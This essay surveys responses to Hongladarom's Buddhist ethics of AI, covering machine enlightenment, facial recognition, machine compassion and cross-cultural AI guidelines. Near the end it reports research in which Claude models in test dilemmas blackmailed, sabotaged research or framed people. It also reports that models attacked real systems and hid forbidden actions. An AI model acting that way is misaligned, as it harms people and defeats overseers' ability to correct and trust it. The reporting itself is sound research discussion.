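# Responses to Soraj Hongladarom's Buddhist ethics of AI

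## What does Hongladarom propose, and how has it been received?

Soraj Hongladarom is a professor of philosophy at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, where he directs the Center for Science, Technology, and Society. In *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020) he argues that people should judge artificial intelligence against an ideal he calls machine enlightenment, in which a technology is both technically excellent and ethically perfect.

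Hongladarom's proposal concerns the sets of ethical guidelines for AI that governments, companies and professional bodies have issued. In Buddhistdoor's *How Buddhist Principles Can Help Shape a More Ethical AI* (2024), he cites an inventory that had reached 167 of them by April 2020 and argues for a shared foundation beneath them. Under a typical set, developers should protect privacy, be transparent and answer for what their systems do. Hongladarom wants to add an account of where such rules lead. He takes it from Buddhism, the religion of most Thais, which he treats as a source of ideas for dealing with new problems.

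### The Buddhist ideas he uses

*Dukkha*, a word from the Pali language of early Buddhist scripture, is usually translated as "suffering", but it covers more than pain. Someone who wins a promotion, enjoys it for a month and then frets about the next one is also in a state of dukkha, which is why some translators use "unsatisfactoriness" instead. Buddhist practice aims to end dukkha, and a person who has done so is enlightened.

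Interdependence is the doctrine that everything arises in dependence on other things. A face-recognition camera exists because of the photographs used to train it, the people who labelled them, the factory that made its chips and the police force that bought it. According to the doctrine of non-self, which applies the same idea to people, nobody has a fixed, independent self underneath the changing body, feelings and thoughts. Emptiness is the most general version, on which nothing has an inherent nature. Empty things in this sense are still real, but they are what they are only through their relations to other things.

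Compassion, in this tradition, is a commitment to relieve the suffering of all sentient beings. In *Soraj Hongladarom on Machine Enlightenment* (2022), an interview on The Good Robot podcast, Hongladarom connects it to the doctrines above. He thinks people become altruistic by opening themselves up and ceasing to see the world as a collection of egos. This draws on an old argument that if no deep boundary separates one person from another, nobody has a good reason to care about ending only their own suffering. The argument has a logical gap, because someone could accept that selves are not fixed and conclude that nobody's suffering matters much. But Hongladarom presents the change of outlook as something a person works at, which doesn't require proving the argument first.

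Buddhists call that work self-cultivation, the gradual training of conduct, speech and mind. Hongladarom calls not harming others "the number one principle", and he adds not lying, not stealing and not coveting what other people own. Practitioners remind themselves of these principles as often as they can, so that they catch a bad thought before it turns into words or deeds. On this view, ethics is a matter of degree. People can be at different points along the path, and the principles help them progress.

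### The argument of the 2020 book

Hongladarom reaches his main idea, machine enlightenment, in chapter four of *The Ethics of AI and Robotics*. The earlier chapters cover a Buddhist view of nature and personhood, then whether robots can be persons. Three applied chapters follow, on autonomous technology, privacy and big data, and social justice and equality.

Hongladarom's argument starts from the word "good". He told The Good Robot that Thai has two words for the English "good". One describes a car that works well and seldom breaks down. The other is ethical, and concerns how the car fits into people's lives and affects them. He added that Plato and Aristotle treated the two senses as related, and that Buddhists do too, even though they have distinct words for them.

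He then requires any guideline for AI to combine technical and ethical excellence. The remarks about Thai and Greek cannot establish this requirement alone, since they show only that some traditions have joined the two. Examples support it better, because they show that people want both in a machine. A surveillance system that never misidentifies a dissident is technically superb, but few people would call it good technology without qualification. A medical robot designed with the kindest intentions is no better if it drops patients.

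Buddhists follow rules of conduct because the rules lead toward enlightenment. Hongladarom concedes that enlightenment may be impossible to reach in a single lifetime, but the goal still gives the rules their direction. He applies the same structure to machines. The ideal is a technology that is perfect in both senses of "good", and every guideline should move designers toward it. He calls the term "machine enlightenment" a metaphor.

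According to the publisher's summary of Hongladarom's *The Ethics of AI and Robotics*, the ethical half of the ideal consists of realising that all things are interdependent and committing to relieve all beings of suffering. Hongladarom derives inclusiveness from these two. If people's fortunes depend on one another and everyone's suffering counts, then developers may not neglect or marginalise any group, which he regards as very close to social justice. In his A+ Alliance directory profile, *Soraj Hongladarom*, he lists equality, relationality and inclusiveness as central to the book, says that they fit well with feminist AI, and describes his work as "more theoretical".

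Hongladarom told The Good Robot that a Buddhist code for AI "would not look terribly different" from the guidelines of the European Union or other Western institutions, and that it would include privacy, transparency and accountability. He said Buddhism would give such codes "more substance" by paying more attention to inclusiveness, injustice and inequality. His proposal therefore differs from Western guidelines mainly in the reasons it gives for the rules and in how it ranks their importance.

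An ideal of this kind can rank designs when one is better on both counts, but it helps less when the two kinds of excellence conflict. For example, a hospital might get a more accurate diagnostic tool by collecting more of its patients' records, which would reduce their privacy. A perfect technology would presumably avoid this trade-off, but the hospital has to choose among imperfect ones, and knowing what perfection looks like does not settle how much privacy to give up for greater accuracy. Hongladarom's commitment to relieving suffering is the natural basis for that decision, and he uses it that way in his best-known example.

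### Facial recognition

In January 2021 Hongladarom put his view to a wider audience in "What Buddhism Can Do for AI Ethics", an article for *MIT Technology Review*. Abhishek Gupta, a machine learning engineer who founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarised it in the institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021). Hongladarom applies the principle of no-harm to facial recognition and concludes that people should use the technology only if they can show that it reduces suffering, and should not use it to surveil and oppress.

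This rule is demanding because it requires whoever wants to install the cameras to prove that they bring a positive benefit, whereas regulators often leave it to the public to prove harm afterwards. A shop that matched its customers' faces only to build profiles of them would fail the test even if no customer were visibly harmed, because it could not show that the cameras relieve any suffering. And since compassion extends to everyone, the assessment must consider everyone who walks past the cameras as well as the people the operator means to help.

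Hongladarom does not think every use would fail. In his interview with The Good Robot, he mentioned a Thai company that develops facial recognition and knows about the ethical problems. He granted that some applications may bring tangible benefits, but warned of invasion of privacy and a shift of power from citizens to the state. He called for a strong code of conduct that lawmakers could turn into legal mechanisms, strict enough to deter abuse "without crippling innovation".

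Hongladarom raises a harder case in his opening remarks to the privacy chapter of the same Montreal AI Ethics Institute report. He had watched a video, which he allowed might be fake, about cameras in China that monitor people's emotions. The best case he could make for such a system was that the authorities might offer help to people who look distressed, or detect diseases such as cancer early from changes in facial expression. An official who had to pass the suffering test could make the same arguments, and some of them might be true.

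Hongladarom objects that nobody has asked the people being filmed for their consent, that they apparently cannot opt out, and that they have little reason to trust whoever holds the data. He bases this on human equality and the consent of the governed, and quotes a Chinese saying in which the people are water and the emperor a boat that the water can sink. He uses no Buddhist terms in this argument, not even dukkha, although he could have, since living under constant watch is itself a form of suffering. He seems to need principles of consent and privacy, in addition to his rule about reducing suffering, to reach the conclusion he wants.

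### Reviews and other responses

Commentators have mostly praised or summarised the proposal, giving at most a sentence or two of reasons. This may be partly because the field is small. Stefania Travagnin, who does not discuss Hongladarom, wrote in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?* (2026) that the relationship between Buddhism and AI "is still in its infancy", with most Buddhists using the technology and few trying to shape it.

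The warmest praise comes from John Weckert, a professor of computer ethics at Charles Sturt University in Australia. He called *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* "a major contribution" and "required reading for anyone working in this field", and liked its "refreshingly different perspective". The publisher uses this endorsement to promote the book, and Weckert does not say in it which of Hongladarom's arguments persuaded him, so it shows little more than that a specialist found the book worth reading.

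The sociologist and bioethicist James J. Hughes reviewed the book for the *Journal of Buddhist Ethics* in July 2021, under the title *The Ethics of AI and Robotics*. In the extract that the publisher quotes, Hughes calls the literature on the ethics of AI enormous, credits Hongladarom with "a wide familiarity" with it, and says that he draws on Buddhism for "pointers" toward ethical AI. Hughes does not assess machine enlightenment in the extract, and because publishers choose favourable extracts, it doesn't show whether he had objections.

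In a short commentary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gupta observes that organisations find principles hard to put into practice. He thinks self-cultivation might make them "more actionable" because it fuels the other values. This is plausible, since self-cultivation gives each engineer something to do day to day, such as noticing that a feature exists mainly to impress a manager, whereas a principle such as accountability describes how things ought to turn out. Hongladarom also warns of technologists who build a wall around themselves and use technology only to enrich themselves or their egos, a problem that a checklist is unlikely to address.

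Gupta does not describe a procedure, though, or a team that has tried one. Training one's own mind is also very different from what engineers prefer, which in Hongladarom's experience is something they can grasp easily and embed in their algorithms. Gupta's broader conclusion is the modest one that people can learn a lot from schools of thought with no direct connection to AI. A web digest of 31 January 2021, *What can Islam and Buddhism teach us about the ethics of regulating artificial intelligence?*, is similarly receptive. It pairs the *MIT Technology Review* article with one on Islam, and its writers said they were "fascinated" by both.

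Phrakhru Sangkharak Chesdha Chotimunto, a monk who teaches at Mahachulalongkornrajavidyalaya University, a Buddhist university in Thailand, has published a proposal that sounds much like Hongladarom's. In *Buddhism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he recommends Buddhist ethics as "the core of AI ethics governance", with the goals of "technical excellence and integrity excellence". These are close to the two excellences in Hongladarom's 2020 book. Chotimunto does not mention or cite Hongladarom, and the earlier work on Buddhism and AI in his references is a 2008 article by Somparn Promta and Kenneth Einar Himma. The resemblance may come from indirect influence or a common tradition. Because Chotimunto is not responding to Hongladarom, he cannot be counted as a supporter or a critic.

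In the Thai abstract, Chotimunto speaks more modestly of using Buddhist ethics to fill out the ethical principles for AI. He also attributes ethical perfection to the people who use AI, whereas Hongladarom attributes it to the technology. His practical advice includes sorting training data into a wholesome group, which promotes welfare and peace, and an unwholesome group, which breaks ethical rules or the law. He concludes that safety has to begin with human morality, and Hongladarom would probably agree.

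Hongladarom restated his view in 2024 in "Buddhism and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", a chapter in David J. Gunkel's *Handbook on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. T. D. Wilson, an emeritus professor at the University of Borås in Sweden, singled out the chapter in a review of the volume, *Handbook on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2025). The review gives the fullest summary of Hongladarom's recent position. According to Wilson, the main thesis is that actions that decrease dukkha are good and actions that increase it are bad. On this view, people should avoid AI that adds to any unsatisfactory state, and approve of AI that reduces such states and leads ultimately to nirvana, the release from them.

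Wilson illustrates this with two cases. A student who has a chatbot write an essay may feel good at first, but the student's dukkha grows when the university punishes them. A self-driving car frees its owner from the routine of driving, but if the system creates circumstances in which the owner is hurt or killed, it cannot be ethical. The car case shows why Hongladarom wants technical and ethical excellence together, since the technical failure is also an ethical one.

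The essay example is weaker. If the harm of cheating lies in the punishment, a student who is never caught has done nothing wrong, and a Buddhist would surely disagree. A better explanation would mention the effects on the student's own mind, namely the habit of deceit and the craving for a grade without the learning. That explanation draws on self-cultivation, which Wilson leaves out.

The omission matters because Wilson accepts as "entirely justified" the claim that Buddhist ethics offers a different perspective from both deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, and consequentialism, which judges them by their results. But a rule that approves whatever lowers dukkha and condemns whatever raises it is, as it stands, a rule about results. Showing that Hongladarom offers something else would require bringing in the training of character and the broad meaning of dukkha, and Wilson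 does not make that argument. He does complain that the volume has too little about Aristotle, Kant, Bentham and more recent ethicists, but he is criticizing the whole collection and does not single out Hongladarom.

Wilson also mentions that Hongladarom uses the chapter to reply to criticisms of the 2020 book, but does not say what they were or who made them.

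## Can a machine be compassionate, and does the proposal depend on it?

An obvious objection to "machine enlightenment" is that a machine without a mind seems unable to make any progress toward it. The ethical half of Hongladarom's ideal consists of understanding interdependence and committing to relieve suffering, and both require a mind.

How serious this is depends on which of three claims Hongladarom means by the phrase. Take a robot that helps a patient who has fallen out of bed. The first claim is that the robot could feel compassion for the patient, or even become enlightened. The second, more cautious claim is only that the robot could reliably do what a compassionate nurse would do, whatever goes on inside it. The third is that the robot's makers should use enlightenment as their standard when they decide what the robot is for and how it handles people. They could do this even if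 the robot were not conscious.

### Hongladarom's reply

In 2022 Kerry Mackereth, one of the hosts of The Good Robot, asked Hongladarom whether a machine could follow Buddhist principles as a set of rules, and whether it could achieve enlightenment. After discussing codes of conduct, he said that the term "enlightenment" was a metaphor, and that to say machines can become enlightened "would be absurd, or perhaps in the next 100 years, who knows!" He saw no possibility that a machine would become conscious soon, "let alone enlightened". But he defended machine enlightenment as "something to aim for", as enlightenment is for Buddhists.

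Hongladarom does not seem to have revised this view since. He gave the interview five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but a machine that converses fluently is not necessarily conscious, so he need not change his mind because of the newer systems. In his review of the 2024 handbook chapter, T. D. Wilson mentions no reply from Hongladarom about machine minds or practicality.

Hongladarom speaks of machine enlightenment as a metaphor, which answers the charge that he credits machines with minds but also changes what the ideal contains. For a person, enlightenment means freedom from all suffering. A machine that cannot suffer has that freedom already, as does any inanimate object, so only the ideal's concern for other beings' suffering can still guide anyone. Self-cultivation changes too, because a Buddhist who practises catching unkind thoughts improves through their own effort, while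 a robot improves through its engineers' effort. The ideal then works as a standard for the engineers, who have minds and can answer for falling short of it.

On this reading, the proposal depends to some extent on how machines behave, but not on whether they are conscious. Their behavior matters because a standard for makers is of limited use if the makers cannot get a system to behave well without supervision.

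### Could a machine feel compassion?

According to the abstract of *All about the human*, Lin (2023) argues from Buddhist premises that robots cannot have an ethics of their own because they cannot suffer and have no conscience. Lin accepts that there can be ethics about robots and that people have duties concerning them, but calls robots moral objects without "concrete moral status". Lin does not present this in the abstract as a reply to Hongladarom, and the two could agree on most of it, since a rule about how to design a robot is ethics about robots in Lin's sense. They would disagree only if Hongladarom expected the robot itself to take up the Buddhist path.

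The doctrine of non-self removes one common reason for thinking that a robot could never be compassionate, which is that it merely runs processes and has no self. Buddhists hold that human beings have no fixed self either. But the processes that make up a person include feelings, and a robot would still need those.

Lin's point about suffering does not quite settle whether a machine could be compassionate. Buddhists regard Buddhas as supremely compassionate even though Buddhas no longer suffer, so compassion cannot require current suffering, but it may require having suffered before. A Buddha knows what grief is like, much as a doctor who has recovered from an illness knows what her patients are going through. A robot that had never suffered would know about grief only from descriptions.

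James Hughes, who later reviewed Hongladarom's book, argued in 2012 that a machine would first have to acquire the illusion of being a self and later see through it. Buddhistdoor Global's *The Dharmic Conundrum of AI* (2016) summarises his essay, "Compassionate AI and Selfless Robots". In Buddhist psychology as Hughes presents it, self-awareness comes with craving and this illusion. The machine would learn that objects are permanent, and then that the same objects are always changing and depend on other things, while keeping both views in mind at once.

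Creating an enlightened machine would then involve a great deal of suffering, because its makers would first have to create a deluded being full of cravings, with no guarantee that it would progress any further. Hughes thinks Buddhists would probably consider it unethical to design self-aware machines that could never progress beyond an animal level. He also warns against making a machine too happy. In Buddhist cosmology the gods, or *devas*, live in great pleasure, and a machine with emotions like theirs would lack empathy for those who suffer.

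If Hughes is right, Hongladarom's own ethics gives him a reason to call machines "compassionate" only as a metaphor. He judges facial recognition by whether it reduces suffering, and by that test a laboratory would struggle to justify building a machine that can suffer.

Thomas Doctor and co-authors offered a more hopeful account in 2022. *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) summarises and builds on it. On this account, care drives intelligence. Every agent has a "light cone", roughly the range of things in space and time that it can care about. A bacterium deals with the sugar around it, while a parent saves for a child's education ten years ahead. An agent that tries to relieve more suffering, in more places, has to understand more, so its intelligence grows with its concern. The model for such an agent is the bodhisattva, who vows to work for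 the liberation of all sentient beings. Designers might then begin with a commitment to others and skip the stage of craving that Hughes considers necessary.

However, concern can be wide without being kind. A general who plans to conquer a continent also has to keep track of many people over many years. Doctor and his co-authors may be right that caring for everyone would take great intelligence, but it does not follow that a very intelligent system will care.

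Some Buddhists would extend the possibility of enlightenment much further. A Buddhistdoor Global article about the robot Sophia draws on a teaching that even grass and trees have buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment, and finds the same potential in AI, though it accepts that Sophia is not yet sentient. If grass also has this potential, the potential gives no more reason to expect compassion from a robot than from grass.

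### Could it act compassionately without feeling anything?

A patient on the floor mainly needs help getting up. Laukkonen and colleagues define compassion as an orientation toward reducing suffering rather than a particular feeling. They quote the Zen teacher Shunryū Suzuki's remark that "there is only enlightened activity". If they are right, a machine without feelings could still have the part of compassion that matters most to the patient. Their argument is relevant to Hongladarom's proposal, though it is not a reply to it.

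They want to build four contemplative ideas into AI systems. A mindful system would keep watch on its own processes and notice when it had picked up a harmful subgoal. Emptiness would lead it to treat its goals and beliefs as provisional. Non-duality would weaken the boundary between its own interests and everyone else's, and boundless care would extend its concern to all beings. For boundless care they give a formula from active inference, a theory in which an agent tries to reduce the mismatch between its model of the world and what it observes:

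$$F_{\text{care}} = \int q(s,w,u)\,\ln\frac{q(s,w,u)}{p(o\mid s,w,\gamma_w)\,p(s,w\mid u)\,p(u)}\;ds\,dw\,du$$

Here *q* stands for the system's current beliefs about its own states (*s*), the well-being of others (*w*) and its possible courses of action (*u*). *p* is its model of how these fit together and produce its observations (*o*). The system tries to minimize *F*. Laukkonen and colleagues represent much of the compassion with γ*w*, which sets how heavily the system weighs signs of other people's distress as evidence.

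Turning that setting up would make the system attentive to distress, but not necessarily inclined to relieve it, since a torturer is also attentive to distress. To make the system relieve distress, designers must also build in an expectation that people will be well, so that the system treats someone's pain as an error to correct. Laukkonen and colleagues intend this and describe an earlier framework that works this way. The commitment to relieve suffering would still come from the designers, as in Hongladarom's metaphor.

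Their experiment was much simpler than the formula. They gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, 100 harmful requests from a safety benchmark called AILuminate. They tested the requests unchanged as a baseline, and with each of six prompting techniques: emptiness, relaxing prior assumptions, non-duality, mindfulness, boundless care, and an integration of the principles. A language model then scored the answers on seven criteria. Most of the techniques raised the safety scores by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.05). The integrated prompt did best, with particularly notable results on self-harm, sexual exploitation and hate speech.

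A few sentences of Buddhist-inspired instruction can change how a model answers dangerous requests, and the method is easy to try. But the experiment compared these instructions only with no added instruction, so it does not show that the Buddhist content caused the change. Telling the model to consider who might get hurt, or giving it a paragraph of Kant's ethics, might have worked as well. The judge may also have favoured answers that sounded caring. Because the benchmark contains only harmful requests, it could not detect whether the model had become too cautious to answer legitimate ones, such as a grieving user's question about sleeping pills.

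Laukkonen and colleagues call the work a pilot. They hope to produce qualities such as self-monitoring and a willingness to revise beliefs, but note that existing benchmarks mostly measure outward behaviour. Prompting is also a weak test of whether they can produce these qualities, because it does not change the model's training.

They leave open whether a system could truly grasp these ideas without being conscious. Contemplatives describe non-duality as an insight into awareness, and a system without awareness would have nothing for that insight to be about. They also speculate that a machine might need conscious experience to be truly aligned with human values. If so, reliably compassionate conduct would depend on machine consciousness, and Hongladarom could not set that question aside so easily. Simpler machines count against this speculation. A bank's fraud detector protects customers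 without feeling anything for them, although it faces a far narrower range of situations than a general assistant does.

### Turning the ideal into something an engineer can build

Even if a machine could act compassionately, an engineer cannot derive a specification from the ideal of enlightenment. Suppose a team is building a chatbot for lonely people. It might talk for as long as the user likes, or end the conversation after an hour and suggest that the user phone a sister. Both designs aim to relieve suffering. The team could not choose between them by consulting the code of conduct that Hongladarom envisages, which is much like existing ones.

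Madan (2025) makes a more detailed attempt, using Hindu sources instead of Buddhist ones. *ArGen* describes a method for turning ethical principles into training rewards and tries it on a medical information assistant. A language model scores the assistant's answers against each principle. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same question and adjusts the assistant toward those with better scores. A separate layer of explicit rules, written as computer code, also feeds into the rewards. The principles come from texts such as the Bhagavad Gita and include *ahimsa*, or non-harm, which is close to Hongladarom's "number one principle", and *dharma*, or duty. The assistant's adherence to its proper scope improved by 70.9% over the baseline.

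That figure measures whether the assistant keeps to its assigned domain. In the Gita, dharma is the subject of a long and painful conversation in which Krishna urges the warrior Arjuna, who does not want to fight his own relatives, to do his duty. In Madan's system, a function called "dharma_scope_check" helps to stop a medical assistant from answering questions outside its remit. The function is useful, and an auditor can read its rule, which is an advantage over values buried in a neural network. But it captures hardly any of Arjuna's problem, and an engineer could have wanted the same function without reading the Gita. Compassion would lose much of its meaning in a similar way if designers rewarded sympathetic phrases or counted referrals to a doctor.

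Laukkonen and colleagues suggest a looser method: developers train a model on a written charter and let it interpret the clauses. One sample clause is "Regard others' suffering as your own misalignment signal". The method keeps more of the original meaning because it relies on the model's understanding of ordinary language. They acknowledge that a system might comply with the charter superficially while bypassing its intent. They also want the charter to leave room for questioning its own principles, including emptiness, which would otherwise become the kind of dogma it is supposed to prevent.

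Whether training can produce anything like a stable character is partly an empirical question, and researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published relevant evidence, though not in response to Hongladarom. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations cut the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A far smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well as a set of direct examples 28 times its size, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. This fits Hongladarom's view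 that rules need reasons behind them, at least for language models. But Kutasov and colleagues could not rule out harmful conduct in situations they had not tested. Seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that safety work increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to understand misaligned behaviour and catch it during training and use. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes bad motives harder to spot.

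While trained character remains this unreliable, makers have to apply the standard to their own decisions as well as to their machines. The team with the chatbot could check whether its users are less lonely after three months than at the start. If they are lonelier, a team that took Hongladarom's ideal seriously would have to change or withdraw the product, even if it had followed every item in its code of conduct.

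## Can a Buddhist foundation serve people who are not Buddhists?

A developer who has never practised Buddhism could agree that a chatbot should leave its users less lonely, and still ask why a Buddhist ideal should govern her work. Hongladarom takes up this question in his 2024 Buddhistdoor essay. He wants a global regulatory framework for AI that all cultures can accept, and he thinks a Buddhist or Buddhist-based theory would secure agreement better than the alternatives. His argument has roughly five steps:

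1. The drafters of AI guidelines list principles without a theory to explain why those principles are there.
2. The main Western theories fit Asian settings badly. Kant's ethics is formal and abstract, which Hongladarom considers the opposite of Asian ethical traditions. Utilitarians attend only to pleasure or "utilities", and miss what makes a life meaningful.
3. All cultures live in the same material world, and everyone wants to be happy and to avoid suffering.
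4. Suffering stems from a mistaken view of reality, so people can end it permanently only by realising that things are empty of any inherent nature.
5. An ethics that starts from a correct view of reality can therefore give different cultures common ground.

For the first step, Hongladarom draws on Anna Jobin and her team, who compared 84 guidelines. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy were among the most common principles, but none appeared in all 84. He infers from the overlap that the drafters had some theory in mind, even if they never stated it. They may also have copied one another, since a ministry with three months to produce a guideline will probably start from an existing one.

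His case against the Western theories is weaker. Emptiness is about as abstract as any idea in ethics, and Buddhist philosophers wrote long technical treatises on it, so abstraction alone can't make Kant's ethics unsuitable for Asia. Hongladarom gave better reasons in a keynote at a workshop in Macau, which Wenting Meng (2024) summarises in *Navigating Latest Trends in AI Ethics*. He said that people usually justify privacy as an individual right, but rights often conflict. He also said that many modern virtue ethicists, who focus on good character, do not specify the good life that virtue should bring about. These objections apply in Europe as much as in Asia, so they suit his search for a global theory.

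### Functional universality

Hongladarom does not expect everyone to become a Buddhist, which he calls impossible and contrary to the Buddha's intention. He uses the term functional universality for common ground that cultures can share in practice without adopting Buddhist language or belief. His model is the meditation app, which lets someone follow a guided session without hearing about Buddhism. He is content as long as the session does what it is supposed to do. Similarly, a Catholic hospital and a secular one could both refuse software that ranks patients by how profitable they are, the first because it believes God made every patient in his image and the second because its charter promises equal care.

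Cultures can share a practice only as far as they agree on its purpose. For example, a person who meditates to sleep better and a monk who meditates to be free of craving might use the same recording and disagree about whether it works.

Hongladarom finds a similar limit in the work of Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher who distinguishes thick morality, a particular culture's values in full detail, from the thin versions that cultures share. A television viewer may sympathise at once with foreign protesters whose signs call for "justice", but the viewer and the protesters would probably disagree once they had to spell out what justice requires. Similarly, drafters in Brussels and Bangkok can both write "fairness" and mean different things.

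The wish to avoid suffering is also thin. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that imitates a dead parent. One family might find it comforting, while another might think it keeps them from grieving properly, though both want to suffer less. Hongladarom accepts that such cases need more specific judgments, adapted to local conditions. Walzer, however, thinks people abstract thin morality from the thick moralities they already have, so it cannot be their foundation. His distinction therefore doesn't support Hongladarom, who wants his shared premise to be a foundation.

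### What non-Western guidelines contain

A year before the essay, Hongladarom had looked at how much the guidelines have in common. For *Non-western AI ethics guidelines* (2023), he and his research assistant Jerd Bandasak tried to survey every non-Western guideline available in English or Thai, looking for cultural elements. On the surface, the drafters used the same language as Western ones, but closer reading turned up distinctive elements. For instance, many drafters tell developers to "be ethical" without specifying what that means. Hongladarom and Bandasak interpret such features through the broad cultural traditions behind them.

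The choice of languages may have affected the result. Governments often publish in English for foreign investors and diplomats, so English texts are likely to sound more Western than guidelines that exist only in Arabic or Chinese.

One of the essay's two examples is Thailand, where the digital economy ministry's first principle is that AI must enhance the country's economic competitiveness. Hongladarom wonders how that could be an ethical principle, but finds it understandable because Thai officials talked mainly about development for decades. He had already written in *The Thailand national AI ethics guideline* (2021) that Thailand wants both to join the more advanced economies and to keep its traditional values, and has not resolved the tension. According to VietnamPlus' *Thailand drafts AI ethics guidelines*, the first principle also covers sustainable development, and the ministry wrote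 the draft with Mahidol University and Microsoft Thailand. Because an American company's subsidiary was involved, the guideline is uncertain evidence of what Thai culture values.

His other example is a Chinese guideline that includes "harmony". He does not name the guideline, but the Bangkok Post's *Will AI be guided by Western or Asian values* reports that the Beijing AI Principles similarly call for harmony and cooperation in developing an AI ecosystem. Calling for harmony among technology companies is very different from calling for harmony between citizens and the state, so Walzer's point about "justice" also applies to "harmony".

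Hongladarom and Bandasak conclude that what people call universal in intercultural ethics rests on many cultures' desire to live and work together, and not on a moral standard above all cultures. Tingting Sui and Sebastian Sunday Grève cite the paper in a 2024 article on a Confucian algorithm for self-driving cars, though the citation alone doesn't show whether they agree with it.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 2024 essay. If cultures should build their ethics on a correct understanding of reality, that understanding is correct whether or not a given culture accepts it, so it looks very much like a standard above cultures. Hongladarom has a possible answer to this conflict between his texts. Cultures may look for agreement because they want to live together, and find it because they share a world. In an article on the information ethicist Charles Ess, Hongladarom observes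 that information technology makes it harder for any group to remain isolated, and that people who disagree about theory still have to persuade one another rationally.

He made a similar argument about relativism in the Macau keynote. According to Meng, he said that cultures' ethical judgments are more alike than different, and that cultures share values such as honesty, compassion, love and sympathy. He proposed to build universal values "from the ground up", starting from natural conditions in each culture, and suggested that the way AI systems work limits how far values can diverge. This last claim is plausible for some engineering matters, since a medical system that gives wrong diagnoses is bad everywhere, but less so for surveillance, since the same camera can serve a government that values privacy and one that does not.

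### Whether non-Buddhists need emptiness

One difficulty in the essay is the step from suffering to emptiness. A Christian or Muslim engineer may hate suffering as much as any Buddhist and still believe that God gave each person a lasting soul. She would reject the claim that suffering ends only when people see that nothing has an inherent nature. Hongladarom's ethics is not common ground if it depends on that claim. Without it, the remaining premise is that everyone wants to be happy and avoid suffering, which was also the starting point for Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism.

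For practical purposes Hongladarom chooses to do without emptiness, writing that one "only needs to point out" the common wish to avoid suffering. But emptiness supports some parts of his theory that this wish cannot. A company can accept that everyone wants to avoid their own suffering and still care little about anyone else's. Hongladarom relies on non-self and emptiness to connect concern for one's own suffering with concern for other people's. He also counts as suffering *saṅkhāradukkhatā*, the unsatisfactoriness of everything that depends on conditions, which he thinks people can end by realising emptiness.

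Other traditions also lead people from self-concern to concern for others, through ideas such as the golden rule or equal rights. In his interview with The Good Robot, Hongladarom suggested that Christians could accept the Buddhist advice not to build a wall around oneself, because shutting out other people also means shutting out God. People in each culture could then have their own reasons for a shared practice. This is a reasonable account of how people with different beliefs cooperate, but it makes Buddhism one support among several rather than the foundation.

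*Classical Ethics in A/IS*, by a committee of the engineering association IEEE, goes further in this direction. It discusses ethics for autonomous systems and lists earlier work by Hongladarom, but does not assess machine enlightenment. The committee restates the Buddhist goal in secular terms as the reduction of suffering and compares it with the Epicurean ideal of freedom from fear. It thinks many philosophies can contribute to the goal if people define it together. It also says that Buddhists simply assume that liberation from suffering is good. An outsider might find that unsatisfying, but every theory has to start from some assumption, and utilitarians likewise assume that happiness is good.

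### What the foundation adds

Hongladarom concedes that a Buddhist code would look much like the European Union's, so regulators may wonder why they need a new foundation. He answers by pointing to inclusiveness and inequality, but justice and fairness were already among the most common principles in Jobin's study, so any contribution must lie in how Buddhists interpret or rank them.

In his keynote, Hongladarom proposes counting an algorithm as socially biased when its results deepen existing cultural or racial biases, which he includes among the unsatisfactory conditions that his theory aims to eliminate. A simple test for equal treatment might flag, for example, a scholarship program that gives extra weight to applicants from poor provinces. Hongladarom's test would probably allow it because the program narrows a gap. This gives "fairness" a definite meaning, though a secular egalitarian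 could propose the same test.

Hongladarom asks for less transparency than some guidelines might. He points out that he can't explain how his brain works at the level of neurons, but can explain why he thinks what he thinks. An AI system should likewise give its justification, without necessarily revealing every computation. But a system may offer a convincing justification that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. People do this too, though we usually know more about their motives.

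Privacy shows more clearly how two foundations could support the same rule and still lead to different decisions. IEEE's committee explains that on a Buddhist view privacy protects values that a society needs to function well, rather than self-subsisting individuals, who ultimately do not exist. Suppose a man wants to sell his genetic data, which also reveals much about his sisters. Someone who treats privacy as his individual right might let him, whereas someone who thinks first about relationships would have a reason to object. But a government could use the same Buddhist reasoning to claim that society functions better when the police can read everyone's messages. An individual right gives citizens firmer protection against that.

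Self-cultivation, the other part of Hongladarom's answer, offers something most codes lack, but it is not uniquely Buddhist. In an essay in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020), Ryan Khurana makes a similar case from the Greek virtues of prudence, courage, temperance and justice. He argues that companies either ignore principles or bend them to their own interests, so the people who build AI need to care about being good. His suggestions include regular exercises on moral problems and a practice from the Apollo program, in which rival teams had to write up the case for the option they opposed. Khurana is not responding to Hongladarom, but he shows that someone can reach much the same advice without Buddhism. That supports functional universality and weakens the claim that the Buddhist theory is needed.

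### Virtue or results

Hongladarom rejects utilitarianism, yet his dukkha standard seems to judge AI by its results, as consequentialists do. Scholars of Buddhism have debated the same problem in the Buddhist tradition as a whole, without reference to Hongladarom.

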